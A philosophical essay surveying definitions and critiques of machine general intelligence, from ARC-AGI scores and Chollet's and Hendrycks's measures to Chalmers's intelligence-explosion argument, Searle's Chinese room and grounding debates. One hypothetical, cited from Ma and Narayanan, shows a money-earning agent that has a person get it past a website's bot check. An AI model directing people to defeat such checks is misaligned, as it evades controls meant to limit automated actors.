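Chollet's approach led to the ARC-AGI tests, which consist of unfamiliar problems. The third version, from March 2026, puts the player into a new interactive environment without instructions. Harvey's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (2026) reports that people solved all of it, while the leading models that month scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had solved 85% of the visual puzzles in the previous version. These figures illustrate how much a verdict can depend on the choice of test. They don't describe AI's abilities at the end of 2026, because newer models have since replaced both.

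### Matching a well-educated adult

Chollet's measure sets no level at which a machine would count as an AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set one in *A Definition of AGI*, which requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and test machines on each with adapted versions of psychologists' tests for people. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each contributes up to 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. They leave out six physical or sensory abilities in the model, including smell and touch.

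GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The models did best where stored knowledge helps and had severe gaps elsewhere, especially in storing new long-term memories. By contrast, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a scale in 2023 on which ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI", because it did at least as well as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which they did not specify.

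The total score can hide missing abilities, so 57% doesn't mean that a system is a little over halfway to AGI. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that 90% on speed adds nine points even if the system can't retain anything new between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise objects that an average lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score 90%, yet it might be unable to hold down a job. This problem doesn't affect the definition of AGI itself, since a system needs full marks in every ability to reach 100%.

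*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system may do all this only when someone prompts it or has to act on its own initiative. The difference matters considerably for the danger that Harris describes.

### Algorithms and lookup tables

All the tests so far could in principle be passed by rote, and many people feel that rote answers don't count. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to make that feeling exact. A lookup table stores every answer separately, while an algorithm stores a rule once and reuses it. Choi defines the "intelligence density" of a system S as:

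I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other more briefly. C(S) is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its program and stored data.

In Choi's terms, the school method of multiplication counts as knowing how to multiply, while a lookup table counts only as memorisation. The school method needs a table of 100 single-digit products, at about 7 bits each, and perhaps 100 bits of rules for carrying and combining digits, so C is about 800. There are 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, which has a base-2 logarithm of about 6.6n. The density is therefore 6.6n/800, which is about 0.008 for one-digit numbers and about 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it grows without limit as the numbers get longer. A lookup table needs a new entry for every new pair,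 so its density falls towards zero.

Ned Block imagined a conversational version of the lookup table, now known as Blockhead, which stores a reply to everything anyone could say. Choi calculates that for conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table would need 10^400 entries of about 1,300 bits each, and its density would be about 10^−400. Nobody could build it, because the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

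Choi's measure distinguishes rules from lists well, but it is a poor measure of general intelligence. A short program that repeats whatever anyone types also has a fixed length and no limit on its independent outputs. By Choi's definition it therefore knows copying, and because it is so short, its density is higher than that of the multiplication program. Choi accepts that specialised machines have high densities, and that brains and language models have low ones because they cover many domains. Density therefore doesn't correspond to what people mean when they call a mathematician more intelligent than a calculator. The distinction between knowing and memorising doesn't help either, since Choi classes an addition algorithm, a language model and a human brain as systems that know.

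Choi also assumes that an adequate definition must give the same computation the same value in any material. A measure of computation can be defined that way, but the definition is then not evidence that intelligence is substrate independent.

### A crow, a lookup table and an AI model

The differences between the definitions matter more because the definitions disagree about actual cases, whereas people roughly agree about what is hot. The table shows how three of them, Chollet's, Hendrycks's and Choi's, apply to a crow, a Blockhead that also covers images and sounds, and AI models of 2025 and 2026.

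| Case | Efficiency at learning new skills | Match with a well-educated adult | Knowing or memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Good, at the kinds of task crows face | Very low | Probably knows some domains |
| Giant lookup table | None | Up to 100% | Only memorises |
| AI model | Under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 (GPT-5.5) | 57% (GPT-5) | Knows many domains |

Crows of one species make hooked tools in the wild, and crows can work out new ways of getting food with fairly little practice, which fits Chollet's definition. But a crow can't read, and it would score almost nothing in mathematics or general knowledge on tests made for people. Its brain has a fixed size and copes with an endless variety of scenes, so Choi's reasons for saying that a human brain knows its domains should also apply to a crow's brain. It is hard to say, though, how to measure the size of a domain like "finding food".

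The lookup table learns nothing, because whoever filled it in worked out every reply in advance. It could still get full marks on the ten abilities. It would even seem to remember, if each stored reply depended on everything that came before it.

The verdicts differ because people use different criteria for intelligence. Someone who measures a crow against an educated adult is using human abilities as the standard, and someone who refuses to call the lookup table intelligent is judging the method as well as the result.

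Harris's argument needs only a definition of intelligence based on results, since a machine that outcompetes people is dangerous however it works, and the impossible lookup table poses no threat. But under that definition, "intelligence is information processing" is slightly misleading. Intelligence would be a kind of success, and the claim would be that information processing is enough to achieve it.

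### Those who deny that general intelligence exists

Some critics question whether general intelligence exists at all. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing, "artificial or natural", and called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different problems require different abilities, which can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but for the same reason they are bad at long-term planning. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan doubts that IQ tests measure anything so fundamental. Teenagers now pass calculus classes that almost nobody could have passed a few centuries ago, and he attributes this to accumulated knowledge and new priorities, without assuming that they are cleverer than their ancestors.

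Gopnik's point about trade-offs is a good argument against a single system that is best at everything, but a weaker one against a machine that combines several systems with different strengths.

Steven Pinker also rejects the idea that general intelligence is a single power that a machine could have in ever greater amounts. He thinks that intelligence is a collection of devices, each with knowledge of how to pursue some goals in some domain, and that it makes no sense to ask when AI will exceed "human-level" intelligence. He also holds that information processing is sufficient for intelligence. These views are consistent, because every device could run on information processing. But denying that intelligence is general casts doubt on the forecast that AI will exceed human-level intelligence, since improving some of the devices might not improve the rest.

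### LeCun's argument and Hassabis's reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast in December 2025 that general intelligence is "complete BS". As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, he argued that the term is only a name for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. People are terrible at chess, for instance, because they lack the memory and speed to search many possible moves.

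LeCun had offered what he called a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" years earlier, in an interview transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. He supposes that each fibre is either on or off, and that the brain has to learn to answer yes to some set of patterns and no to all others. He then asks how many different sets there could be.

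With two fibres there are 4 patterns (both off, both on, or only one of the two on). Each can get a yes or a no, so there are 2^4, or 16, ways of answering. Three fibres give 8 patterns and 2^8, or 256, ways. A million fibres give 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with about 301,000 digits, and the number of ways of answering is 2 raised to the power of that number. (In the transcript LeCun gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of functions, but that is the number of patterns. The slip understates his case enormously.)

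LeCun says that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, and a simple count confirms this. If B bits are enough to describe all the connections in a brain, there are at most 2^B possible arrangements of those connections, so they can produce at most 2^B functions. Choi estimates roughly 10^14 bits for the human brain, which allows at most 2^(10^14) functions out of about 2^(10^301,030).

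LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every physical system. Nearly all the functions he counts have no pattern, so the only way to specify one is to list its answers, and the list would not fit in the universe. No computer that anyone could build would be noticeably better than a person at learning them. LeCun has shown that nothing physical is general in this sense, which is a reason to use a less demanding definition of generality.

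LeCun's other, more telling example from the interview is a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. No information is lost, yet LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see properly, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart. A simple artificial network in which every input connects to every unit would learn equally well from pictures scrambled in this way and from unscrambled ones. If LeCun is right about the outcome, human vision depends on an assumption about the world that is built into the brain's wiring.

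Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder quotes him conceding that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. He argued that a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he called both brains and current AI models approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, and go on to develop science and the 747.

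The part about Turing machines proves less than Hassabis suggests, because even an old office computer is roughly universal. Learning a function from examples is harder than following instructions to compute it. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no single algorithm can learn every computable function from examples, however many it gets. For any learning algorithm, someone can construct a computable function that changes its pattern whenever the algorithm settles on a guess. If "capable of learning anything computable" means that one learning procedure would always succeed, the claim is false for digital machines, and also for brains if brains work by algorithms.

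Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply to Hassabis that brains have finite memory, time and attention, so even a roughly Turing-complete brain would handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That returns the debate to counting how many problems a brain can solve. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is the better argument, because it concerns problems that people actually meet. People fly aircraft and prove theorems, though they didn't evolve to do either. "General" seems a fair name for the ability to learn such a variety of unfamiliar things, if nobody takes it to mean "unlimited".

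The two sides may be closer than their tone suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at any important human task and could also do useful things that people can't. Harris could replace "general intelligence" with that phrase throughout his argument, and the danger would be no smaller.

### Strange intelligence

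Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that some systems are more general than others, but deny that anyone can place them all on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and a system is more general if it can do this for a broader range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weigh them. If one formula gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula that was about as plausible would give a very different result.

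Suppose system A scores 9 at mathematics and 2 at handling people, while system B scores 5 at both. A leads by 5.5 to 5 if mathematics counts for half of the total, but trails by about 4.3 to 5 if it counts for a third. No fact about A or B determines which weighting is right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar", because it resembles our own, and AI "strange". AI combines superhuman abilities with failures that hardly any person would make. Researchers can make an image classifier misidentify the object in a photograph through changes that people don't notice. Critics have treated such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers responded consistently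 to image features that people can't see.

It follows that neither one absurd mistake nor one brilliant result, such as a high IQ score, shows whether a system has general intelligence. This seems right, but both sides of the debate about AI regularly ignore it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and propose giving up the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. They expect people to keep some advantages over machines as long as the two work differently. This argument is less secure, because a third system, C, with 10 for mathematics and 6 for handling people would beat both A and B whatever the weights. Superintelligence would be a case like this, or very close to one. The lack of a single scale makes many comparisons meaningless, but it doesn't prevent one system from being ahead almost everywhere. A difference in design is only weak evidence that machines won't get that far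 ahead of people.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers foresaw the objection in 2010 and restated his argument about superintelligence without the word "intelligence". He argues that machines might improve explosively, with each generation designing a better one, and he relies only on specific capacities that can be compared between systems. One capacity, G, has to be self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G is also better, at least in proportion, at creating systems with G. The other, H, is a capacity we care about, such as doing science, that increases when G does. He suggests programming ability as a possible G and some kind of reasoning as H.

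Suppose people can build a system whose G is δ times their own, where δ is greater than 1. Since the ability to create systems with G grows at least in proportion to G, the new system can build one with at least δ times its own G. Each later system can do the same, so after n generations G is at least δ^n times the human level. If each generation gains 10%, G is more than a hundred times the human level after 49 generations. H also rises, provided that a high enough level of G brings any given level of H. Chalmers concludes that both capacities will far exceed human levels unless something such as a disaster prevents it.

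Systems with more G only have to be better at creating other systems with H; they don't need more H themselves. Chalmers uses happiness as an example. Good designers aren't especially likely to be happy, but they might be good at designing creatures that are. The correlations also only have to hold within some type of system that people or machines can build.

This is a good answer to the objection that the danger argument fails because "general intelligence" has no clear definition. Nobody has to decide whether a crow is more intelligent than a language model, and G and H could both be high in a system with many strange weaknesses. Programming ability is also much easier to test than intelligence.

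The reply doesn't show that any capacity is self-amplifying in the way the argument requires. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Gains that started at 10% and halved with each generation would never add up to more than about 21%. The result also depends on how the capacity is measured. If G doubles each time, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, its logarithm to base 2 rises only from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3, so the same growth is steady on a logarithmic scale. Defenders of the argument have to explain why the scale that shows an explosion is the one that corresponds to what a system can do.

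The connection between G and H is just as uncertain, and Chalmers calls it a substantive open question. Better programming might lead to better science but do little for waging war or making peace. A machine that could outmanoeuvre humanity would presumably need many such abilities at once, and the idea of general intelligence was attractive because it implied that they would occur together. Chalmers can make his argument without the term, but he still needs abilities to improve together in machines, and the correlations that psychologists find in people are poor evidence that they will.

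The reply also leaves open what a digital computer can do, because it replaces one question about general intelligence with a separate question about each capacity. Programming is an easy case, since computers already write programs. If some other capacity that matters for the danger required a brain or a living body, no amount of programming ability would give it to a digital machine, although the machine might design something else that had it.

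## Searle's objection that running a program is not understanding

John Searle accepts that a computer might one day converse in Chinese as well as any native speaker, but he denies that running the right program would be enough to make it understand any Chinese. If he is right, a mind requires more than computation.

### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. Suppose a man in a restaurant orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer by using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

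Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked the claim that such a program literally understands the story. He gave the name "strong AI" to the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind, and proposed to test it by imagining himself doing the computer's work.

Searle imagines that he is alone in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are "meaningless squiggles" to him. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes. Then they pass in a third batch, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and the rules a program. They call the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody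 outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

People also ask him questions in English, which he answers because he understands them. His answers in both languages look equally good from outside, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that following the program isn't enough for understanding, and that a computer following the same program has nothing that he lacks.

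He gave a more general version of the argument in 1984, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, and words mean something to the people who use them (semantics).
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
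4. Therefore programs are not the same as minds, and are not enough to produce them.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support the premise that syntax isn't enough for semantics. Chalmers parodies the argument by reasoning that recipes are purely syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The parody confuses a written recipe with baking, and Chalmers thinks Searle confuses a program with a computer running it. A program does nothing until a computer runs it, and the running computer is a physical system in which some states cause others.

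This is a good objection to the numbered argument but not to the Chinese room, where Searle imagines actually running the program. Searle could also reply that following a recipe with sand instead of flour won't make a cake, and that silicon may likewise be the wrong ingredient for understanding. The numbered argument therefore adds little to the thought experiment, and most of the dispute has been about whether anything in the room understands Chinese.

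Searle also objects to the phrase "information processing", and this objection matters for Harris's premise. When people read a story, they process information that means something to them. If the phrase requires this kind of meaning, Searle thinks computers don't process information, because their symbols have meaning only for the people who write the programs and read the results. If it doesn't, computers do process information, but so do stomachs and rainstorms, much like the warming rock. Many philosophers reply that a state can stand for something without anyone to interpret it if it has the right causal connection to that thing, somewhat as smoke carries information about fire. Searle doesn't accept that such connections could ever be enough for meaning.

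### The powers of the brain

Searle also holds that brains cause understanding through their physical and chemical make-up, much as leaves produce sugar. He later called this view biological naturalism. He says a machine could think, because "we are precisely such machines", and he thinks an artificial machine with neurons sufficiently like ours could too.

Searle allows that a brain made of different materials, such as a Martian's, might also understand things. He regards this as an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He rules out only that something could understand solely because it runs a certain program. The same program could run on water pipes, or on a computer built from small stones and a roll of toilet paper, as Joseph Weizenbaum showed, and Searle thinks these are plainly the wrong materials for understanding.

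Searle's view requires only that a thinking machine have causal powers equal to the brain's, though people often cite him as arguing that only living brains can think. He doesn't say what those powers are. The philosopher Margaret Boden replied that what scientists know about how neurons support thought concerns the information they carry, not their biochemistry as such. Steven Pinker attributes the relevant powers to the pattern of connections between neurons. If either is right, a computer might have these powers too, and Searle's concession about Martians would extend to silicon. He can't rule this out by comparing understanding with photosynthesis, since whether the two are alike is the point in dispute.

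Searle's objection also makes it a puzzle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how understanding could have evolved. Natural selection favours animals for what they do, so understanding would bring no advantage if a system without it could behave in exactly the same way. Searle could reply that evolution had only cells to work with, and that cells may be unable to produce such flexible behaviour without producing understanding. Similarly, birds evolved flapping wings because they needed to fly, although aeroplanes fly without flapping.

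### Simulated storms and simulated calculations

Searle observes that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to "leave us all drenched", or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He thinks people who expect this are confusing simulation with duplication.

The comparison works for storms because we care about what they do to roofs and crops. It works less well for things like proofs and chess moves, which are the same whatever produces them. If a computer simulates an old mechanical calculator, wheel by wheel, and someone enters 17 × 24, the simulated wheels have no weight, but their answer of 408 is as correct as the physical machine's.

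Chalmers offers a rule for telling these cases apart. A simulation of something is the real thing if being that kind of thing depends only on how its parts affect one another, and not on any other details. Calculating seems to pass this test and raining fails it. (Artificial hearts show that the line isn't always where one expects. They are made of different stuff from natural ones, but they pump real blood.)

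Searle would not accept that the computer has done what a person does. He says it prints "4" when someone types in 2 plus 2, but has no idea that "4" means 4. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines don't literally add, and said that people do the adding by using them. But even if Dretske was right, anyone who needs to know 17 × 24 can use the machine's answer. Searle's comparison with storms therefore fails for the results of thinking, but it may still hold for understanding, because someone can write down a correct proof without understanding it.

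Many physical tasks are more like a calculation, which a computer can actually perform, than like a storm, which it can only simulate. A surgeon's brain can't remove a tumour by itself any more than a simulated surgeon can. It sends signals to her hands, and a computer could send signals to a robot's hands.

### The systems reply

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man in the room does not. On this view, the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. The rules, the stored symbols and his notes are other parts.

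Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, yet he still wouldn't know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers. Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, neither does a system that is only part of him.

Ned Block and David Cole deny that Searle would become the system by memorising the program. Cole imagines that people ask the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would come from the program and its database, so they would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. A program might also answer questions in Korean, as a character who had different memories and denied knowing Chinese. There would then seem to be two speakers, neither of them Searle. Cole thinks that running a program could create a new mind, distinct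 from both Searle and the machinery, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about what that mind understands.

Searle objects that this assumes what it needs to prove. The supposed Chinese speaker knows only that one squiggle follows another, and the only reason to believe this speaker exists is that the answers are good. Searle disputes that good answers prove understanding.

The man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing in the room understands it, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. No single neuron understands English, for instance. The philosopher Tim Maudlin says that Searle never answered this point adequately. The systems reply defends computationalism against Searle's argument, but it gives no reason to believe that computationalism is true or that there is a Chinese-speaking mind in the room.

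The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland doubt that intuitions about the room are good evidence. They compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He would have to wave it hundreds of trillions of times a second to produce visible light, and a man shuffling paper in Searle's room is likewise far slower than a brain. The analogy shows that a seemingly obvious conclusion can be wrong, but it doesn't show that Searle's is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than us would not show that we don't understand our own languages.

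In a 2020 survey, 67% of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and 18% said that it does. Some philosophers agree with him about the room but think a computer in different circumstances could understand, so the 67% may not all accept his conclusion about computers in general.

### The robot reply

One such change would be to put the computer in a robot that can see through a camera and act with arms and legs. A child learns what a hamburger is by seeing, holding and eating one, and perhaps a robot could learn in a similar way.

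Searle first points out that anyone who says this has conceded that thinking isn't only a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. The symbols are still squiggles to him, and he understands no more than before.

Jerry Fodor, a founder of the computational theory of mind, agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the brain's program isn't enough for having beliefs. But he thought a robot could have beliefs if it had the right kind of causal connections to the world. In Searle's example, those connections run through a man. Fodor accepted that this is the wrong kind of connection, but accused Searle of inferring from this one case that no right kind exists. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

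Searle's answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, since he again considers whether the man understands, not whether the robot does. But his remark about the concession is fair, because if the robot reply is right, a program alone isn't enough for understanding, and computationalism in its purest form is false. That would not rule out machine understanding, since cameras and motors are readily available.

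### The brain-simulator reply

Suppose instead that a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If the computer doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see why she does.

Searle finds this reply odd coming from a believer in strong AI, because he thought the whole idea was that we can know how the mind works without knowing how the brain works. He then replaces the computer with water pipes. The man in the room opens and closes valves according to the rules, each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and the right answers come out at the end. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

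Searle's answer about the pipes is probably his weakest. In the original room, he could appeal to the fact that he would know he understood no Chinese. With the pipes, he relies on a feeling that plumbing can't understand anything, but anyone who looked only at the cells of a living brain might feel the same about them. Copeland also finds a logical error. A man can simulate a network of neurons without understanding Chinese, but it doesn't follow that the network itself doesn't understand it.

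Other philosophers have imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. She goes on talking as before. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that Searle's view seems to imply that at some point she would stop meaning anything by her words, although nobody could hear a difference. Chalmers finds it implausible that a basic mental property could disappear in this way. It does seem strange, but that doesn't prove it couldn't happen, and no conversation with the patient could settle the matter, because by assumption she would say the same things either way.

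### Connecting symbols to the world

The robot reply depends on grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the problem of grounding symbols in 1990. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that he compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to other Chinese words, so the person never learns what any of them stand for.

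A language model trained only on text seems to be in that position. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no such system can learn meaning, however large it grows. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages, and begins to reply in place of one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

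The octopus is a poor guide to what language models can do. They have learned from far more text than two islanders could write, including plenty about bears, and they can give sensible advice. ChatGPT can also explain the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger", but that doesn't settle whether its words mean anything to it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They learn patterns in what people write about the world, and their users connect the words to the world. On this view, a model's word "hamburger" is about hamburgers only because people read it that way, as they do the word on a menu.

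People borrow the meanings of words too. Most people who can talk about kiwi birds have never seen one, but they learned the word from others, who learned it from others, and so on back to someone who had seen the bird. Language models get their words through similar chains, but a model trained only on text has to borrow all its meanings, whereas people learn some through their senses. Whether a model can borrow all its meanings depends on what meaning is, and philosophers disagree about that.

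Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, think that a system could instead get its grounding from a digital environment. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what it will observe, understands causes, and learns from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, because language models predict text well without it. They think the other three do need it, because an agent can't prefer one state to another, or find out what its actions cause, unless something outside its symbols, physical or not, responds consistently.

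Their example is a language model that browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. A person asks it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small programs, see which pays best, and do more of that. The person helps only by following its instructions, for example to transfer money or get past a website's check for bots. The agent has no body, but its results depend on what customers do.

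They also answer the objection that digital signals are too coarse to capture a continuous world. The engineer Claude Shannon proved that a signal can be reconstructed exactly from samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency. Few people can hear anything above 20,000 cycles a second, so a little over 40,000 samples a second can capture all the sound most people hear.

None of this would persuade Searle. Ma and Narayanan say that interaction solves the problem of the Chinese room, but they don't discuss his answer to the robot reply. The man in the room could receive the agent's sales figures as more symbols he couldn't read, without knowing that they were about money.

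A more damaging objection is that even a very simple program arguably has all four properties in their definition. A program that learns to find the exit of a small maze on a screen has a goal, predicts where its moves will lead, and improves with experience, but hardly anyone would say that it has general intelligence. To exclude it, they would have to require a rich and varied environment, and the richest one we know is the physical world. They concede that physical intuition, such as a feel for how objects fall or how to grip them, may be practical to learn only with a body, but they reply that an agent can be intelligent without that intuition. That may be true of an agent that stays online, but a system that could never learn to handle objects would lack part of what people mean by general intelligence. In their own example, the agent also relies on a person with a body whenever it needs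 to act outside the digital world.

The objection shows at most that general intelligence needs some kind of body, which a robot has. Some critics make a different claim from Harnad's, that the body must also be alive. They argue that only living things have needs of their own and can find new uses and dangers in their surroundings.

### What Searle allows machines to do

Searle's argument sets no limit on how intelligently a machine can behave. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, because he wants to show that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs and still understand nothing. He also allows for a robot whose entire behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's. He says we would find it "irresistible" to credit such a robot with a mind until we learned that it was only following a program.

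Even so, people use the Chinese room to predict that machines will fail. Ma and Narayanan cite it just after claiming that a program that only manipulates symbols could not generalise beyond its training. That claim may or may not be true, but it is about performance, and Searle's argument doesn't support it. The man in the room can answer new questions as well as old ones if the rules are good enough.

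A machine could therefore be as intelligent as any person without understanding anything in Searle's sense, if intelligence is defined by results, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. It could win a lawsuit, outwit a rival or design a bridge that stands, even though Searle would say it didn't know what a bridge was.

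## The objection that only living things can find new meanings in the world

Searle allows that a computer might behave exactly like an intelligent person, but some critics in biology deny even that. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that a generally intelligent agent has to discover new uses for the things around it, and that no algorithm can do this. If they are right, a digital computer can't have general intelligence, however much computing power it has.

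### The engine block and the coconut

The argument relies on the idea of an affordance, which the psychologist James Gibson introduced in 1966. An affordance is something the surroundings offer an agent, good or bad, given its goals and abilities. A step lets someone climb, and a locked door keeps them out. People often find new affordances when they improvise, using objects for purposes they weren't made for. For example, someone might stop a leak in the ceiling by wrapping a cork in a waxy rag, stuffing it into the hole and holding it there with duct tape.

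The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires finding and using new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm works within categories and rules fixed beforehand, and can find only what follows from them.
4. Therefore no algorithm can find new affordances, and none can be generally intelligent.

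Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. Manufacturers make it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles, or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. Someone who knows it works as a paperweight can deduce that it is heavy, but not that it has a hard, sharp corner. Roli and colleagues call the number of uses "indefinite", meaning that nobody can know all the uses in advance, whether or not there are infinitely many.

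They compare this with a planning program, which takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and looks for a series of actions that reaches the goal. It could work out how to open the coconut if its programmers had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues don't count this as a discovery, because the answer was already implicit in what the programmers supplied. The program is like a child with Lego bricks, who can build a huge number of things, but only by joining bricks in the ways their shape allows. With sticky tape and a cutter, the child could make things that nobody could define in advance.

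They argue that a robot would have the same problem. While moving at random, it might bump into the engine block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it would have no way to know that these properties matter for opening coconuts and that pushing the block to the left does not.

The claim that general intelligence involves improvising seems right. A person who could use each object only as the manual describes wouldn't seem very intelligent, and even crows improvise tools. The claims about algorithms are more doubtful.

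### What a fixed alphabet rules out

The description of algorithms fits old planning programs well. But in a learning system, programmers usually fix the format of the input, such as pixels or pieces of words, and let the system form its own categories. Roli and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the categories are still "implicitly given" by the algorithm and its training. The system can find correlations only between variables that its designers defined, and its training optimizes a measure of success that they chose.

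But even a small, fixed grid of black and white pixels allows an astronomical number of ways to sort pictures into two groups, as with the nerve fibres in LeCun's example, and each way is a possible category. One category might be pictures of cats, and another pictures of objects with a corner sharp enough to crack a coconut. The designers don't list these categories, and training determines which of them the system learns. The pixels fix its categories only in the sense that the alphabet fixes English novels, which can be original even though they all use the same 26 letters.

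Roli and colleagues' argument works only if "ontology", their word for the program's fixed categories, changes meaning partway through. It could mean the categories that programmers wrote down, but learning systems routinely go beyond those. It could also mean everything that the system could ever represent. Nothing can go beyond that, but this is no handicap, because the trick with the coconut may already be included.

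Suppose a program has a simulated world containing only shapes, masses and forces, with no category for tools. To open a coconut, it tries dropping the coconut on different parts of the engine block. On a flat face, a force of 1,000 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres gives a pressure of a million pascals, and the shell holds. On a corner, the same force on a tenth of a square centimetre gives 100 million pascals, and the shell cracks. Roli and colleagues could say that this result was implicit in the mechanics the programmers supplied. That is true, but the way to crack a nut was also implicit in the mechanics of the real world before anyone did it, and we still say that somebody discovered it. The Lego example has a similar answer. A program that represents bricks as solid shapes, rather than as units that can only click together, can also represent cutting and taping them.

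A format can leave out information that a system needs, though. Roli and colleagues describe a riddle whose numbers make sense only if one counts the closed loops in the digits, so that an 8 counts as two and a 6 as one. A program could solve it from a picture, but not if it received the digits only as quantities, without any information about their shapes. Human senses also miss information. We can't see the ultraviolet patterns that guide bees to flowers, but we discovered them with instruments, which a machine could also use.

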